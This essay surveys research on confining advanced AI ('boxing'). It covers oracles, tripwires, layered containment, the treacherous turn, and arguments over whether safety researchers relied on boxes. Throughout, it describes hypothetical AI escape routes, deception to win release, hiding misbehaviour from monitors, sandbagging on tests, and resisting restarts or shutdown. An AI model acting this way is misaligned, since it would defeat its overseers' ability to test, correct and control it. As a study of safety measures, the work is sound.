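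Sotala and Yampolskiy were "somewhat cautious" in recommending ready-made confinement software. A team that runs an elementary confinement protocol may think it has done its duty. If a box halves the risk of each experiment but makes the team feel safe enough to run three times as many, the total risk rises by about half. Sotala and Yampolskiy also noted that a box is much less reliable when developers add it to an AGI that wasn't designed for confinement. This is a particular problem for ready-made software, because the unprepared teams it is meant for would have designed their AGI without a box in mind.

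Giving an AGI less reason to escape can also strengthen containment. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss a proposal by Carl Shulman to give an AGI goals that are easy to satisfy. For example, the AGI might get 99.9 per cent of its maximum reward as long as it cooperates, and people could cut off the reward if they suspected misbehaviour. If a successful escape would bring the full reward and a failed one would bring nothing, the AGI should try to escape only if it is more than 99.9 per cent sure of succeeding. But the AGI would also have a strong motive to hide anything that people might mistake for misbehaviour.

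The survey also covers proposals to replace the human guards with other AIs. In 2007 Armstrong suggested a chain of systems, in which people check an AGI slightly more capable than themselves, that AGI checks a slightly more capable one, and so on up to a superintelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy objected that this replaces the problem of building one safe AI with the possibly harder problem of building several. The chain can break at any link, and people still have to find a trustworthy system to put at the bottom.

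They listed confinement, oracles and motivational weaknesses such as Shulman's among the most promising proposals for the medium term, along with regulation and enhancing human abilities. For the long term they preferred AGIs that learn human values, with human-like architectures as a possible alternative. They thought confinement could help a careful team build an AGI but could not guarantee the safety of a sufficiently intelligent one or stop others from building unsafe ones.

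The survey was written too early to take proper account of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought these questions to a much larger audience. Bostrom counted boxing as one of several kinds of capability control. He described capability control as "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure", because people would eventually have to get the AI's motivation right unless they planned to keep it confined for ever. This judgement concerns what boxing can achieve in the long run and leaves open how useful a box would be in the meantime.

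Bostrom's more damaging argument is that a long record of good behaviour in the box is poor evidence that an AI will behave well outside it. An unfriendly AI that is still weak has a reason to behave well, because good behaviour will get it released. Once it is strong enough, it stops cooperating, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn. Good behaviour in the box becomes even weaker evidence as the AI understands its position better.

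### A place on the research agendas

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote the accompanying list of priorities, later published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Its section on long-term security has one paragraph on containment.

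Russell, Dewey and Tegmark treated containers as a fallback that might be useful if researchers had not solved two other problems, which they called validity and control. Validity means that a system that meets its formal requirements also behaves as people want, and control means that people can still correct it once it is running. If containing AI in general proved too difficult, they suggested designing an AI and its container together, to fit the container to that system's strengths and weaknesses. They also expected the work to interest computer security researchers, who would have to defend against attacks from inside a system as well as from outside.

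FLI's longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, has about three pages on containment and related safeguards, far more than any of the other agendas. It repeats the paragraph from the priorities paper but treats containment as more than a fallback, adding that extra safeguards would be appropriate for testing any potential superintelligence even if validity and control seemed solved. James Babcock and János Kramár were among those who contributed research topics, so its coverage of containment is not independent of the papers they published with Yampolskiy in the next two years.

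The document sets four requirements for a container. The container should prevent the AI from having arbitrary effects on the world, be hard to disable by accident, let researchers inspect the AI in detail, and be something AI developers want to use. The document covers the last requirement in the most detail. Developers should be able to run the same experiments on the same hardware, with familiar tools and without losing much speed. The document proposes releasing the software as open source and treats adoption by leading AI researchers as a key measure of success.

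Many of the proposed projects are small enough for a student to start on. One is to find out whether a program can hide parts of its log by inserting control characters that change what a terminal displays. Others are to work out when it is safe to copy and paste an AI's output, and which file formats the AI should be allowed to use. Prizes could encourage outsiders to look for flaws in existing virtual machines. A much larger project is to work out how an AI might break out using technology that people have not invented yet, limited only by the laws of physics. It is hard to see how anyone could finish it, since a list of unknown technologies can never be complete.

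The section on psychological containment proposes repeating the AI-box experiment and documenting the strategies and counterstrategies, which Yudkowsky's secrecy rule had prevented. It also suggests learning from how governments stop individuals from using nuclear weapons without permission. A laboratory could screen and watch its operators, require two people for critical decisions, and stage false alarms to see how people decide under pressure. These measures are better suited to stopping one rogue operator than an AI that has persuaded everyone, but they would at least avoid relying on a single gatekeeper, as Yudkowsky's games did.

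Even this document ranks the ability to read an AI's beliefs and goals as "perhaps even more" important than containment, because people will eventually want to use the contained system, and the AI, knowing this, may deceive them to gain their trust. Containment can't reveal whether it has done so. The document therefore recommends monitoring the AI's thinking closely enough to catch the moment it first has the idea of deceiving people. It calls this moment the treacherous turn, although Bostrom uses the term for the later point when the AI acts. The earlier moment is much more useful for monitoring because the AI has not yet had time to hide its intentions.

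Other research agendas left containment out. MIRI's technical agenda, which Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote in 2014, has three main topics: agents that reason reliably, agents that tolerate their designers' errors, and ways of specifying values. The second topic includes corrigibility, which would remove an AI's motive to resist correction, whereas containment is meant to stop it from acting on that motive. MIRI's 2016 agenda on machine learning lists eight problems, none of which is containment. But Sotala had given MIRI as his affiliation when he recommended looking into confinement software, so the omission does not mean that everyone there thought the subject worthless.

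*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, was probably the most influential list of safety problems among machine-learning researchers. Its five problems are harmful side effects, reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the designers did not intend), oversight when human feedback is expensive, safe exploration, and situations that differ from those in training. Containment is not on the list, and related ideas appear only as possible remedies for reward hacking. Developers could use a sandbox to isolate an agent from its reward signal, or leave deliberate vulnerabilities as tripwires and stop the agent if it exploits one. The small role of containment is not surprising, because the paper was about accidents in machine-learning systems that people could already experiment on. Such accidents, like a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, do not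 involve a plan to escape.

### Two paragraphs under "Other"

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), by Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter, devotes several pages to giving an AGI the right values and has separate headings for reliability, corrigibility, security, intelligibility and safe learning. It covers boxing and oracles in two short paragraphs under "Other".

Everitt, Lea and Hutter wrote that keeping a highly intelligent AGI in its box may be infeasible, but that boxing could still be useful for "more limited AGIs". For the first claim they cited Yudkowsky's games and the preprint by Alfonseca and colleagues. Neither is strong support, because the games are only anecdotes and the preprint's theorem does not rule out a box that restricts outputs. Vinge's and Chalmers's arguments about a mind far cleverer than its guards would have supported the claim better. For the second claim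 they cited the guidelines by Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, who would have agreed with both claims.

Everitt and his co-authors were more specific about encryption. In 2017 Andrew Trask had shown how to train a neural network under homomorphic encryption, so that its predictions are also encrypted. This was a very small working demonstration of one component of Christiano's box. They did not discuss how to decide which outputs are safe to decrypt, which Christiano had identified as the hard part.

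The same part of *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes a tripwire that Martin and colleagues worked out in 2016 for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns from rewards. An agent that has died receives a reward of zero at every later step, so if all its rewards while alive lie between −1 and 0, dying is at least as good as staying alive. For example, an agent that expects an average reward of −0.1 a step for 1,000 steps expects a total of −100 if it stays alive and zero if it dies. An agent clever enough to find a way to end its existence will therefore do so, while a weaker agent keeps working to reduce its losses.

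The designers could therefore let an AGI destroy itself at about the point where it became dangerous, without having to recognise that point themselves. Adding 1 to every reward would put the rewards between 0 and 1, and the same agent would then try to survive.

This result is elegant, but it depends on the designers controlling how the agent values its own destruction, which is easy in a mathematical model and hard in a trained network. The approach could also fail in practice if the developers restart the system each time it destroys itself, because a system that expects this has a reason to prevent them from ever restarting it again.

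### When others don't use a box

All these judgements concern whether a box will hold. A separate objection assumes that it does:

1. If one group can build a superintelligence, others will be able to build one soon afterwards.
2. Some of these groups will not box theirs, or will let it out later.
3. An unboxed superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, and a superintelligence that stays in its box can't do much to stop it.
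4. A working box therefore does not by itself make the world safe.

The first premise is plausible because ideas spread and computers get cheaper. But "soon" could mean weeks or decades, and the objection is much weaker if it means decades.

Sotala and Yampolskiy gave several reasons to believe the second premise. A free AGI is more useful to its owner than a confined one, especially where speed matters. Trading programs already traded within fractions of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each trade, so a firm that kept its AGI as an adviser would lose money to a firm that let it trade. Armed forces were moving from weapons that fire only on a person's order towards weapons that fire on their own under a person's supervision. If one competitor frees its system, the others may feel they have little choice but to do the same.

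Some people would also have personal reasons to free an AGI. James Miller, whom they cite, pointed out that someone close to death might do so in the hope that it would save them. This would be rational for a person who valued their own survival above all, even if the chance of being saved was small. Other designers might think it wrong to imprison an advanced mind.

People can also go from consulting a contained AI to obeying it without anyone deciding to release it. Sotala and Yampolskiy took an example from a medical expert system called APACHE. As doctors come to trust such a system, they may begin to follow its recommendations automatically, and a doctor who disagrees may find those recommendations hard to challenge. Following the system's advice is also a good way to avoid blame. At that point the system is making the decisions, although it still only answers questions.

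A policy of universal boxing fails if even one group makes an exception. Suppose ten groups have superintelligences, and each is 95 per cent likely to keep its own boxed. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten do so is only 60 per cent. Better engineering does not improve this figure, because each failure is a group's choice not to keep its system boxed.

The third premise needs the most care. Not every unboxed superintelligence would be harmful, since its makers might have given it good values. A boxed one can also affect the outcome through its answers, for example by helping people secure their computer systems before another group's AI attacks them. But a boxed AI that has to work through people is at a disadvantage against one that acts directly at machine speed, so the premise seems right if the gap in speed is large but doubtful if it is small.

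Sotala and Yampolskiy accepted the conclusion. They wrote that for confinement to solve the general problem, every successful AGI project would have to adopt it, "at least until safe AGIs were developed". That qualification limits the objection to the period before someone builds an AGI that is safe without confinement. Chalmers had come close to the same objection in his 2012 reply to Yampolskiy, when he predicted that somebody would probably produce an unconfined AI+.

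### Six months with the only oracle

In January 2018 Ben Pace published a LessWrong post called *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk*, where "x-risk" means a risk to humanity's existence or long-term future. Pace advised people to concentrate on technical solutions because he thought humanity had a better record with those than with political ones. Sotala replied in the comments that someone who looks only at the technical problem may not notice that a social problem makes the solution unworkable. He gave oracle AI as an example. Researchers had discussed at length how to keep an AI in its box, but this would be useless if other people had reasons to let theirs out.

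Another commenter answered that everyone who had made a useful contribution on oracles already recognised that letting several organisations keep one for a significant time would end the world. The commenter said their work was meant to help answer a different question, whether a group with sole use of an oracle for half a year could save the world with it.

Sotala said that none of this was in their papers. As far as he could find, Chalmers's 2010 article, Yampolskiy's paper on confinement, *Thinking inside the box* and *The AGI Containment Problem* discussed only whether containment was feasible, which gave the impression that successful containment would be enough. He quoted the whole conclusion of *Thinking inside the box* as an example.

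His complaint is largely fair, but *The AGI Containment Problem* does consider whether competitive projects will use containers, which is why Babcock and colleagues wanted containers that impose little burden. It does not consider what happens when a rival uses none. Yampolskiy and Sotala had also raised the objection in their survey, but it had little influence on the containment papers Yampolskiy later wrote with Babcock and Kramár.

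The other commenter conceded that the claim about researchers' private beliefs was hard to check, since nobody in the 2010s could have published such a statement in a serious academic journal. The commenter also limited the claim to people whose work they considered useful, a group that included Armstrong but not Yampolskiy. Sotala agreed that the claim sounded plausible, but this made him more frustrated. In nearly every informal discussion he could remember, the standard reply to a newcomer who suggested boxing was that nobody can box an AI smarter than themselves. The discussion then turned to whether intelligence is magic and how far to trust Yudkowsky's games. Sotala thought there were much more compelling arguments against relying on oracles, but he had seen them in detail only in his own papers.

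He was right that the objection about other people is the better one to start with. It doesn't depend on what a superintelligence could say to its guards, so even newcomers who are sure they would never open the box themselves can accept every premise.

The commenter suggested a reason for the silence. If an oracle is meant to give one group a lead that nobody can challenge, which safety researchers call a decisive strategic advantage, then explaining the plan in public sounds like "trust us, you need to let us run the universe". In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had openly discussed the danger that an oracle could give its operator such an advantage. A third participant in the thread thought the plan would push every developer towards building a military AI, because the first AI would have to impose its makers' solution on everyone else by force.

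Some versions of the plan are less alarming. A participant quoted a MIRI fundraising post about using early AGI to automate a "reasonably small set" of scientific and engineering tasks that would be enough to end the period of risk. MIRI expected that a project could do this if early AGI could be used safely at all. The AI would not have to run anything, and a limited system in a good container might be able to do the work. But MIRI did not list the tasks in the quoted passage, and the project would still have to trust the results. *Thinking inside the box* had found no reliable way to establish that trust.

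Time spent on containment also shortens the lead that containment is supposed to exploit. Suppose a project is six months ahead of its nearest rival and needs another year to build an AGI that is safe without a box. If containment makes the work take 50% longer, the project will need eighteen months and will lose its lead. This is a strong reason to prefer light containment, though it doesn't show that light containment would be enough.

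The objection applies less to containment for testing, because testing helps even if only some groups do it. Suppose ten projects each have a 10 per cent chance of releasing a catastrophic system by mistake. The chance of at least one release is 65 per cent. If testing in a container halves a project's risk, that chance falls to 40 per cent when all ten projects test and to 54 per cent when only five do. The risk is still very high, but each additional project that tests reduces it. Partial adoption helps much less with a plan to confine superintelligences permanently, since one unconfined system may be enough to defeat it.

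Sotala noted that his point applies to other kinds of safety work too. He cited Seth Baum's argument that making AI beneficial is partly a social problem, because developers have to choose the beneficial designs. Someone who discovers how to give an AI good values must still persuade others to use the discovery. Persuading developers to use boxing is harder, though, because they would have less reason to reject a free AI with good values. Such an AI would be more useful to its owner than a confined one and might be able to protect people against a bad AI.

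In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (February 2018), Sotala criticised the story behind most discussions of AGI risk, in which a research group builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes from its creators and takes over the world. He accepted that this could happen but warned against concentrating on any single scenario. Containment addresses only the escape in that story and does nothing about an AGI that its owners release on purpose.

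### Later work on boxes

Few researchers took up the subject after 2017. In January 2018 Jason Pittman and Courtney Soboleski published *A Cyber Science Based Ontology for Artificial General Intelligence Containment*. An ontology here is an organised vocabulary that lists the things in a field and the relations between them. Theirs has five levels and 32 terms, taken from the existing literature. It treats humans, the AGI and the "cyber world" as the agents that any containment technology must account for. They wanted to make the field more rigorous and place it within the science of computer security.

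A shared vocabulary would have helped, since Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy changed what they meant by "light" and "heavy" containment between their two papers. But defining terms does not show whether a container works, and Pittman and Soboleski offered no new way to build or test one.

Later that year, Pittman, Jesus Espinoza and Soboleski Crosby wrote *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, a critical review of AGI containment. They warned that stovepiping, or developing containment mechanisms in isolation from each other, may give researchers a blind spot. They also considered malicious AI and the use of generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce examples that another can't tell from real ones. The concern about stovepiping is reasonable, since an AI could exploit a single gap between two mechanisms that each work well alone. It extends the advice in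 the 2017 guidelines to combine different kinds of tools, because designers must also check how the tools fit together.

Alexey Turchin's *Catching Treacherous Turn* (2021) is a more ambitious attempt to bring the ideas together. Turchin arranged about 50 confinement measures in levels, modeled on the safety engineering of nuclear power stations. The first level is to design the AI so that it fails safely. The second is to limit its abilities and install triggers that stop it when it turns treacherous. The third is to isolate it from the outside world, and the last is to stop an AI that has escaped. This last level is a useful addition because most earlier work on boxing dealt only with preventing escape.

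Turchin argued that many independent measures could together give a fairly high probability of containing a human-level AI. If the measures really are independent, fifty that each had only a 10 per cent chance of stopping an escape would together stop it 99.5 per cent of the time. But they may share weaknesses, as the layers of a container do, and an AI that persuaded a single manager might get twenty of them switched off. Nuclear engineers face shared failures too, such as a flood that disables all the backup generators, but an AI, unlike a flood, could search for gaps that its designers had missed.

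Turchin did not expect the measures to hold a superintelligence, and thought they would work only if people used them to prevent an AI from becoming one. Operators of a nuclear reactor keep the chain reaction at a level that produces power without running out of control, and he suggested that there may be a similar level at which an AI is useful but can't break its containment from inside. An AI's abilities would be harder to measure than the speed of a reaction, because operators would have to estimate them from tests that the AI may have a reason to do badly on.

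Turchin still expected any confinement to fail eventually, and proposed running a full AGI only for limited periods. If confinement had a 1 per cent chance of failing each month, a system running continuously would have an 11 per cent chance of escaping within a year and a 70 per cent chance within ten years.

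## What would count as investing in boxing

The claim that safety researchers invested in boxing can mean that they studied it, recommended it as one precaution, built or tested it, or relied on it as their main plan, and each meaning requires a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Not enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They studied it | Papers that analyse how to confine an AI, whatever they conclude | A mention in a list of possible safeguards |
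| They recommended it as one precaution | Advice to developers to confine their systems | An analysis that advises nobody to do anything |
| They built or tested it | Working software, attempts to break it and published results | A design, or a list of projects for others |
| They relied on it as the main plan | Safety plans that fail if the box fails, and little work on alternatives | Any number of papers |

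Evidence that people studied containment can also be evidence that they did not rely on it. Alfonseca and colleagues studied containment and concluded that it was impossible, so they are unlikely to have relied on it. A company director who assumes that engineers will keep a dangerous AI on an isolated computer relies on containment without having studied or built anything.

### Nine works and sixteen authors

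The figures below cover papers, book chapters and preprints that first appeared between 2012 and 2018 and deal mainly with confining an AI or restricting it to answering questions. They exclude forum posts, general surveys and research agendas. A preprint and its published version count as one work.

| What the count includes | Works | Distinct authors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two main papers of 2012 and the two by Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy | 4 | 6 |
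| Also Armstrong's 2013 chapter and his 2017 paper with O'Rourke | 6 | 7 |
| Also the 2016 preprint by Alfonseca and colleagues and Pittman's two papers of 2018 | 9 | 16 |

These figures are minimums, because a full search of journals and conference proceedings would probably find more. Even so, the literature looks small, and a few people wrote most of it. Armstrong or Yampolskiy wrote or co-wrote six of the nine works, and ten of the sixteen authors contributed to only one. Six of those ten wrote the 2016 preprint.

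When Babcock and colleagues surveyed the containment problem in 2016, there was little literature on it. Five of the nineteen entries in their reference list are specifically about confining an AI, and only one of those, Yampolskiy's 2012 article, is an academic publication. The other four are Christiano's post on encryption and three accounts of AI-box games. The list is not exhaustive, since theirs was a short conference paper, and it omits *Thinking inside the box*, which the group cited a year later.

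Citation counts give a rough idea of how many people read this work. In May 2026 Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed 64 citations of *Thinking inside the box*, or between four and five a year since publication. Crossref relies on publishers' reference lists, so it misses most forum posts, where much of the discussion took place. It also counts a citation the same whether the citing author agrees or not.

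### Who paid for it

The 2016 paper acknowledges funding from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, and Effective Altruism Ventures, which connected donors with projects. The 2017 guidelines acknowledge both again, and Yampolskiy also thanks Elon Musk and the Future of Life Institute there for "partially funding his work", which may include research on other subjects. Neither paper gives amounts.

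FLI's first grant round gives some idea of the scale of safety funding at the time. Musk promised the institute $10 million in January 2015, and that July it announced about $7 million in grants to 37 projects. The average grant was roughly $190,000, so a containment project receiving that amount would have had less than 3 per cent of the round.

The acknowledgements show that people who worried about AI thought containment was worth some funding. They are weaker evidence of interest across the field, because the same people appear repeatedly. Tallinn co-founded FLI, as did Victoria Krakovna, who commented on both papers. Babcock and Kramár had contributed topics to FLI's survey of research questions. The two papers, their funding and the survey's three pages on containment came from overlapping groups of people. Donors who support many lines of research also aren't relying on any one of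 them, and a grant to study containment doesn't commit anyone to using it.

### The prototype container

A working container would be much better evidence of investment than another paper. In the guidelines, Babcock and colleagues proposed a prototype built from layers of existing tools. Its developers would publish the source code, with scripts and documentation to make it easy to use, and test the prototype with common machine-learning software, including software that runs on graphics processors and on several connected machines.

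The guidelines set three standards for such a container. It should be sound, meaning that experts could eventually trust it after enough independent review, even if early versions needed simple repairs. It should cover a wide range of ways AGI might arise, since nobody knew whether a company or a university would build it, or with what methods. AI researchers should also be able to work with it. Babcock and colleagues worried that researchers would get round a limitation by breaking something essential to security, so they wanted container developers to work with AI researchers from the start and give them prototypes to try.

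Neither paper reports that anyone had begun to build the prototype. The 2016 paper says that its approach "will require additional work to actually implement", and the guidelines describe what a container will or should do. The papers can't show whether somebody built one later. Other projects from the 2016 list would also have counted as investing in boxing, such as a program that inspects a virtual machine and reports any code that is not on an approved list.

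People did test some related ideas. Yudkowsky's games tested gatekeepers, and Armstrong and O'Rourke tried their counterfactual oracle on a small neural network. Neither tested a container, because the games had no software to break and Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed a perfect box.

Yampolskiy believes that developers now follow much of the advice. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Nate Hagens asked him whether anyone had adopted the safety measures he and his colleagues proposed. He replied that AI laboratories were doing "basically what we initially suggested". He mentioned virtual operating systems, no direct access to hardware and limits on who can interact with a system, and said this approach was safer but still not safe.

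If Yampolskiy is right, companies have invested in containment, but this doesn't show that they learned it from the containment papers. Virtual machines are much older than the papers, which list them as existing tools, and companies have good reasons to use them for ordinary programs. A more distinctive feature, such as tripwires that the AI can't inspect, would be better evidence of influence, as would an engineer's statement that the guidelines had shaped a design. Yampolskiy's third example also fits only part of what the companies do, since they restrict access to some systems but offer others to the public.

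### From containment to impossibility

Armstrong kept working on oracles until at least 2019, mostly on removing their motive to manipulate people. Bostrom gave boxing a limited role in his 2014 book. Kramár later worked at Google DeepMind on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and Babcock joined the team that develops LessWrong. Yampolskiy, who had written or co-written three of the four main papers, came to argue that nobody can fully control an advanced AI. He told Hagens that it had "surprisingly" taken him almost a decade to reach this conclusion.

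He explained the argument in the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), a podcast interview. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People control a system only if they understand what it is doing, can foresee what it is likely to do next and can influence or undo the result.
2. A neural network may weigh millions of features to reach one decision. An explanation that people can follow leaves most of them out, and a complete explanation is too complex to follow.
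3. People can't predict the decisions of a system that is much more intelligent than they are.
4. They therefore can't control such a system, even if it tries to explain itself.

Yampolskiy illustrated the second step with a loan application. A bank may use a system that considers a hundred features to reject an applicant, but tell them only that they have bad credit. This explanation is true but doesn't show how the system reached its decision.

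Yampolskiy also considered what kind of control people might want. A system that does exactly what it is told can be dangerous. If a passenger in a self-driving car says "stop the car" at 65 miles an hour on a motorway, an obedient car will brake in the middle of traffic. The alternative is a system that knows people well and does what is best for them. It might keep them safe, but he argued that they would have handed control over to it.

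The interviewer, Lucas Perry, objected that good parents look after their children well even though the children don't understand most of their reasons. Yampolskiy agreed that an AI could play this role, but repeated that people would no longer be in charge. Part of his conclusion thus follows from what he means by control. Someone content with a wise and kind guardian can accept all four steps without despairing. To worry that person, Yampolskiy needs his further arguments that the guardian would not be kind, for example that it can't serve the values of nearly eight billion people who disagree with each other.

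Perry also asked whether a very high degree of confidence might be enough. Yampolskiy replied that a system that makes a billion decisions a minute would be bound to fail on its first day, even if it was almost always safe. At one error per trillion decisions, it would make an error about every 17 hours. To average less than one error a century, it would need an error rate below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. But this matters only if a single error can be fatal. People can correct most mistakes, and the calculation doesn't include the share that would be catastrophic.

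Yampolskiy's use of Rice's theorem is less convincing. Critics had pointed out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers design particular ones. He answered that perhaps only ten AGI projects in a hundred have a safety team, so the others will in effect produce arbitrary code. But a careless team still writes a particular program. It may well be dangerous and hard to check, but the theorem doesn't show that nobody could check it.

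Yampolskiy's later views leave his judgement of boxing largely unchanged. In 2021 he said that everyone who had looked at boxing agreed it could not work permanently, but that it could help people study a system for short periods, which is close to what he had written with Babcock and Kramár. He has changed his view of what should follow. If nobody can ever build an AGI that is safe without a container, containing one gives people more time for a project that can't succeed. He now wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, with people building only narrow tools, such as a system that only predicts how proteins fold.

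By 2026 he was also more worried about the tests. He told Hagens that developers used to test a system before deciding whether to deploy it, but that a system may now be dangerous, and able to escape, before they finish testing. *The AGI Containment Problem* had warned of this ten years earlier. In the same interview, he made his early work sound more pessimistic than it was. He said that "we published in 2012 about how AI will escape from any confinement environments" and that recent escapes had confirmed the prediction. In the 2012 article he doubted that confinement could last, but he also proposed a protocol for it.

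### The case that they invested

The best argument that researchers invested in boxing is that they gave developers advice that depended on it. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI, wrote that the "conventional past wisdom" on how to avoid an intelligence explosion was that developers should not teach a powerful AI to code, connect it to the internet, give it a public interface that other people's programs can use, or start an arms race. He wrote that the industry had broken all four rules.

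Two of the four rules are containment measures. Under the rule about the internet, the AI should also learn only the minimum it needs to help people, and not how to manipulate them, very close to Chalmers's advice to minimise input. If these rules were common wisdom, researchers had recommended containment as a precaution and the companies had ignored that advice.

Tegmark was in a good position to know, but he was not neutral. He had helped write the 2015 research priorities, which include a paragraph on containment, so he was partly describing advice from his own circle. He also gave no sources for the list. Most other agendas of the period left containment out, so they hardly support the word "conventional". His article, Chalmers's maxims and the papers by Babcock and colleagues do support a more modest claim, that well-known researchers thought developers should keep a powerful AI off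 the internet.

None of this shows that anyone thought the rules would be enough. Tegmark's list includes avoiding an arms race, which boxing cannot prevent, and he wrote that safety researchers had "failed to develop a trustworthy plan".

### The case that they did not

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the lead author of MIRI's 2014 agenda, remember the debate very differently. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall that sceptics were the ones who trusted boxes. These sceptics argued that nobody would be foolish enough to give an AI much freedom, and that its makers would let it speak only to well-trained gatekeepers. Yudkowsky and Soares say they argued against this view.

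They replied that an AI is useful through the same channel that makes it dangerous. If developers buried the computers under a dozen metres of concrete, the AI would be safe but useless. Suppose instead that it may talk to one person, Alice, and people hope to get new technology through her. Alice will have to carry out many steps she doesn't fully understand, because no human could have invented the technology. At that point, they write, the AI has arms and legs: "It's just that we call those arms and legs 'Alice.'"

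This argument doesn't depend on Alice being gullible, so it avoids the usual dispute about Yudkowsky's games. It is strongest for inventions that nobody can check. It is weaker for answers that are much easier to check than to find, such as which of two known drugs to test first, because Alice can understand every step she takes. It also hardly applies to a container used for testing, whose owners want to learn about the AI and don't need it to invent anything.

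Their account comes from one side of the argument, which believes it won, but other evidence supports it. Sotala recalled in 2018 that newcomers who suggested boxing usually heard that nobody can box an AI smarter than themselves. The 2016 paper provides an example of a reassured outsider. It cites a 2014 article in *The Guardian* by the roboticist Alan Winfield for the point that people can easily interrupt current software. If this account is right, the people who relied on boxing mostly saw little need for safety research.

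Some safety researchers and forum members later thought this rejection had gone too far. In March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT browse the web and use other services. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's LessWrong post *gpt 4 plugs in* wrote that Yudkowsky had persuaded technological optimists that boxes would not work, so they stopped using them, and safety researchers were then astonished to see AIs connected to the internet. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had been right about boxes but found it strange to complain "when no one ever said 'this needs to happen.'"

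That is an exaggeration, since Chalmers had said in 2010 that people should certainly design AI in virtual worlds, and FLI's survey had called for extra safeguards when testing a potential superintelligence. But these were recommendations in academic papers and research documents, and the commenter was asking why nobody had made a strong public push. The commenter also admitted that nobody can know whether such a push would have delayed the plugins.

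Another commenter in the thread said they had proposed a modest version of boxing the year before. Developers would train an AI on data that contained nothing about humans or computers, test it in a sandbox, and sell harmless products such as games and simulated landscapes. Safety researchers could study the AI in the meantime. The people the commenter consulted said this might gain a little time but would not contain an extremely superhuman system, and they advised against trying it. A few months later, according to the commenter, the same people thought the plan sounded reasonable compared with what companies were doing.

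A third participant called the neglect of boxing the "largest failure of the AI Alignment community so far". This commenter believed that raising AIs inside simulated worlds was already a workable method, but conceded that OpenAI and other companies would probably have resisted it.

These recollections come from a few people on a forum, so they can't show what most researchers thought. But they suggest one way a field could study containment for years without promoting it. Researchers who judge every box by whether it would hold a superintelligence will reject boxes that could have held the next few models.

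It is also unclear which step would have counted as letting the AI out. Mowshowitz pointed out that programmers could already connect GPT-4, the model behind the plugins, to other software through its public interface. By Tegmark's rules, OpenAI had broken containment when it opened that interface, before it announced any plugins.

### From publication to reliance

Researchers often publish on methods they don't rely on. They may want to show that a method fails, find its limits, or keep it as a backup, and all three motives appear in the containment literature. Even Yampolskiy, who thought people should never release a confined AI, doubted that any box would hold one for long.

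Babcock and colleagues wrote in the guidelines that "essentially no work has been done" on the technical problem of stopping an AGI from tampering with data and hacking its way to the internet. On the human side of containment, they reported "encouraging progress", by which they meant Yampolskiy's and Armstrong's ideas for limiting what an AI can say to its operators.

The praise is too generous. The guidelines say that these limits could prevent even a superintelligent AI from tricking an operator into doing something dangerous, but a yes/no answer can still lead a laboratory towards a harmful drug. Yampolskiy also helped assess his own proposal. The negative remark could be biased too, because authors seeking support for a new project have a reason to make the gap look large. It also applies specifically to AI, since security engineers had worked for years on running untrusted programs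 safely. But it fits the rest of the evidence. In 2016 the same authors knew of no work examining which affordable forms of containment would be most effective.

The lack of engineering is stronger evidence about whether the field relied on boxing than the papers are. Suppose the probability of at least nine papers was 95 per cent if the field relied on boxing and 60 per cent if it was merely curious. Someone who began undecided should then think it about 61 per cent likely that the field relied on boxing. Now suppose that one in ten fields that relied on boxing would have left the engineering almost untouched, compared with eight in ten that were merely curious. The estimate falls to about 17 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but almost any plausible choice would support the same conclusion, because researchers can easily write papers out of curiosity alone but should also build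 software if they are relying on boxing.

Researchers could plan to rely on containers that did not yet exist if they expected developers to build them when they were needed. Babcock and colleagues argued against waiting, because secure software needs years of review by independent experts and some improvements might require deep changes to the next generation of AI tools. They also warned that AGI could arrive sooner than expected, noting that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. If researchers planned to depend on containers and accepted this argument, they would have had to start building them by 2017.
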